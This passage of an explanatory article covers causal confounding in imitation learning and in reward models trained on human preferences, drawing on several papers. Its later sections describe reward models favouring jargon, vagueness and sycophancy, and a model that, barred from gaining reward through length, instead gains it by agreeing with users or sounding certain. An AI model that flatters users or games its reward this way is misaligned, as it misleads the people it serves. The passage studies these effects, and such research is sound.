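| The expert | 33% | 82% |
| A learner that doesn't know the best arm | 8% | 43% |

An expert's pull is evidence in favour of an arm even if the arm pays nothing, because the expert probably had a reason to choose it. When the learner pulls an arm at random and gets nothing, the probability that it is the right arm should fall from 20% to 8%. A learner that treats its own pull as the expert's raises the probability to 33% and becomes more likely to pull the same arm again.

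Ortega and colleagues show six runs of 20 rounds each. In three, the learner treated its own pulls as evidence, and two of these learners settled on a wrong arm. In the other three, the learner treated its pulls as interventions and ended up mostly pulling the best arm. The six runs are only an illustration, and they don't fit the stated probabilities well. One learner pulled the same arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although even a learner certain of the best arm should pull it only 60% of the time.

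In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested a similar problem for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials per setting. After each pull, the learner received a sometimes incorrect signal of whether it had chosen the right arm. In some settings, the learner that misread its own actions kept pulling its first arm and chose correctly only a fifth of the time. A small change in the accuracy of the expert or the signal could determine whether it failed.

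A short calculation of our own explains why the change is so sudden. Let $p$ be the probability that the expert picks the right arm, $q$ the probability of each wrong arm, and $e$ the share of signals that are wrong. Suppose the learner is almost sure of a wrong arm and imitates an expert who would favour it. The log odds of this arm against the right one then change in each round by an average of

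$$(p-q)\ln\frac{p}{q}-(p+q)(1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The first term comes from the learner misreading its own pulls, and the second comes from the feedback. If their sum is positive, the wrong belief grows stronger, and the learner can stay on the wrong arm permanently.

| How often the expert picks the right arm | Share of wrong signals above which the learner can get stuck |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
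| 60% | 14% |
| 40% | 27% |

A better expert therefore makes the problem worse, because a good expert's actions are stronger evidence. Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in their trials. In Ortega's example, 25% of the machine's payouts point the wrong way, well above the 14% limit for that expert.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models can wrongly treat text they generated themselves as evidence of what its author knew. Text written by people does provide this evidence, because people write with knowledge and intentions that the text partly reveals. In a conversation the researchers invented to illustrate the problem, an ordering assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos, but the assistant returns to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. The researchers expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation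 reveals the missing information.

### When imitation can still work

If an expert is available during training, the learner can act first, and the expert can then say what they would have done in the same position. Ortega and colleagues train the learner to predict that answer but keep the learner's own action in the history. Recordings alone don't allow this, because if the learner opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

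Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner's average performance can approach the expert's in long episodes under these conditions:

- The hidden variable stays the same throughout an episode.
- The learner's observations eventually reveal it.
- Early mistakes can be repaired.
- The learner remembers the episode so far and trains on the results of its own actions.
- The learner's model is flexible enough to use this information.

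The average gives little weight to early mistakes, which is more reasonable for a gambling machine than for a car. In two tests with simulated robots, the expert knew the target speed. One learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the other found out the target after 200 steps. Behavioural cloning performed worse when given the last five steps of history. DAgger, which asks the expert to label situations the learner's own actions led to, did not get worse, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

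Different conditions apply when there is only one decision. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers drone footage of a motorway that shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version, the traffic, the tail light and the driver's action each have two possible values, and the best action depends on the traffic and the light together. The driver always chooses correctly, but in the footage each action occurs half the time in either kind of traffic. A learner can reproduce these frequencies exactly by choosing at random, yet it will be right only half the time.

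Their test for whether copying is safe uses the causal graph:

1. Remove all arrows that lead out of the action.
2. Look for a set of variables visible to the learner that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome.
3. If such a set exists, copy the expert's choices given those variables. This reproduces the expert's distribution of outcomes.
4. If none exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee successful imitation by any method.

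On the motorway, the path action ← tail light → outcome stays open. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the outcome, this path would disappear and copying the driver would work. So the learner doesn't need to observe everything the expert observed, only enough to block such paths.

Using every visible variable can make a learner worse at imitating an expert. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the left lane, which depended on both the hidden tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the outcome, but the tail light no longer did so directly. Braking was a collider, so conditioning on it opened a path between action and outcome. The distance from the expert's distribution of outcomes, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.0018 for a learner that did not use braking and 0.2937 for one that did.

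Even if the graphical test fails, a learner can sometimes use the recorded probabilities to match the expert's outcomes. Suppose the action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate result. One action produces this result 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the expert's recordings show it in 65% of cases. A learner that chooses the first action 75% of the time will also produce the result in 65% of cases, and so match the expert's outcomes. The graph must allow the learner to calculate the 80% and 20%, because the raw recordings may be confounded.

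Some hidden variables are unknown even to the expert. A gust of wind that lasts several seconds can push a drone off course and disturb the pilot's next movements, which creates a false link between the drone's position and the pilot's intended response. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses instrumental variables to remove such links. An instrument affects the situation but is unrelated to the noise in the current action, so it isolates changes in the situation that the noise didn't cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) handles both this noise and information that only the expert sees, using the history of the episode as the instrument. Its method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

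### Causal confusion

An imitator can also fail when it observes everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking usually continues for a while, the light predicts the driver's next action well. A learner may therefore rely on the light instead of the pedestrian who made the driver brake, even though the camera shows both. It would then brake only when the light is already on, and so never start braking.

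| Problem | What the learner lacks | What misleads it | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | Information the expert used | Its own actions, read as the expert's | Memory and practice |
| Hidden noise | A disturbance nobody recorded | Links the disturbance creates between situation and action | An instrument |
| Causal confusion | Nothing the expert used | A recorded variable that doesn't influence the expert | Ignoring that variable |

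To test causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Learners given the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform well, or never performed well at all. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than learners without the symbol, but scored lower when they played.

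De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game:

| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

They call this strong evidence of causal confusion, but hidden context could produce the same result, since a learner that sees past actions can treat its own as if they came from someone who saw more. The distinction matters for the repair, because the history can be removed if the current image contains everything the driver used, but otherwise it may be the only source of the missing information.

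To address the problem, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by trying several in the environment or by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions. This is close to invariant prediction, except that the learner can experiment. Trying subsets took only tens of episodes in the control tasks and restored the lost performance in two of the Atari games. Asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. The method can only switch off whole inputs, so images must first be separated into meaningful variables.

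Later methods need less help. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) reports that a system can learn from recordings alone if its designers know that the previous action is the misleading variable. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) find misleading variables by changing the starting state, without consulting the expert. But choosing among recorded inputs can't supply information that was never recorded, such as a tail light the camera didn't capture.

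### When raters write their own questions

Developers also train language models on people's judgements. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training then steers the language model towards answers with high predicted rewards. For a prompt $q$ and answers $u$ and $v$, the usual reward model assumes

$$P(u\text{ preferred to }v)=\sigma\big(r(q,u)-r(q,v)\big)$$

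where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The formula has no place for the rater.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain when an unrecorded trait of the raters, such as expertise, causes confounding. Medical experts tend to ask about specialised topics, get answers full of technical terms and like such answers. If raters write their own prompts, expertise affects both the answers they compare and the choices they make, which makes it a confounder. If researchers assign prompts at random, expertise affects only the choices, which makes it an effect modifier, meaning that experts and non-experts differ in which answers they prefer.

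Suppose half of all raters are experts. Experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and laypeople 30% of the time, whatever the question. When raters write their own prompts, experts ask 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the everyday ones.

| Invented figures | Technical answer preferred, specialised questions | Technical answer preferred, everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raters write their own prompts | 75% | 35% |
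| Researchers assign prompts at random | 55% | 55% |

The reward model in the first row learns that specialised questions call for technical answers, even though the type of question doesn't change anyone's preference. If patients later ask about their own rare diseases and laypeople write 80% of the specialised questions, only 40% of the people asking will prefer the technical answer. Random assignment removes the false effect of the question, but the 55% still doesn't match the preference rate of either group, and it would change with the mix of raters.

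Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. In one part, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and judged which was more harmless. An extended version adds synthetic judgements of each pair by the other standard, which let the researchers vary how often the prompt matched the rater's aim. They trained three models on 30,000 comparisons each. The table shows the models' accuracy on pairs where the prompt and aim did not match.

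| Share of training prompts that match the rater's aim | Aim as an extra input | Separate output for each aim | Separate outputs and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% (as in the original data) | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Adversarial training penalises the network if a second network can predict the rater's aim from the first network's internal representation. This helps when the data contain some mismatched pairs, but with none, all three models do little better than guessing. The same models reach 64% to 68% on matched pairs, so the failure would not show up on an ordinary test set. All three models were given the rater's aim, which is the confounder here. Real datasets often don't record it, which would make the problem harder.

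A reward model can fail in a similar way even when raters don't differ. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar computed every preference from a fixed formula that gave a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. On new pairs where the two qualities conflicted, accuracy was 64.5% when they had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 14% of training pairs involve a conflict when the correlation is 0.9, compared with half when it is zero, so the model has few examples that show which quality matters more. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

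### Length, style and agreement

Researchers can test whether a reward model's preference for some feature simply reflects raters' taste by changing only that feature in an answer and asking people to compare the two versions. If people choose the changed answer as often as the model does, the model has learned their taste. If the model chooses it more often, taste alone can't explain the bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies this approach to several kinds of bias, using 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, to study structure, jargon and length. It measures how far reward models' preferences deviate from people's. The deviation was about 15% for structured answers but more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness. It was also substantial for length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). The models' preference for structure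 therefore seems mostly to reflect people's taste, but they have learned a preference for jargon and vagueness that the people in this test didn't share.

That excess could come from a hidden confounder such as expertise, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The reward models may have learned from raters with different tastes, or jargon may have been correlated with some other quality in the training answers. Repeating the test with experts and laypeople separately would help distinguish these explanations.

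*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference data. Answers can be long for several reasons. Complete answers are often long, for example, so completeness can confound the link between length and preference even if every rater has the same aim. But some of the preference for longer answers is real. The paper describes work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing the length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

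Answers can also grow longer without any preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a system that scored answers against written checklists. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. In that case, the reward for length came from the scoring rule rather than from a rater's taste or hidden aim.

Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. The paper argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, and that length is most likely to be tied to sycophancy and expressed confidence. A model that can no longer gain reward by writing longer responses may instead gain it by agreeing with the user or sounding certain.

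Some raters may prefer answers that agree with them because they enjoy agreement, but the preference can also result from confounding. A rater's beliefs can affect both the rating and the wording of the prompt, which in turn affects the answer. Suppose people who believe in a remedy ask why it works, and sceptics ask whether it does. Each group may then give a high rating to an answer that fits its question because the answer seems correct to them, not because they want agreement. Researchers could measure how much the ratings depend on the rater's beliefs by giving both groups the same questions and answers.

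Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers record who the raters are as well as what they choose, ask them to explain their choices, and show them pairs of answers that differ in one property. The explanations resemble the annotations in UV-DRO, except that raters describe their own reasons instead of guessing what is missing from someone else's record. Assigning prompts at random would remove the confounding by aim and expertise, but laypeople would then have to judge specialised answers they may not understand.
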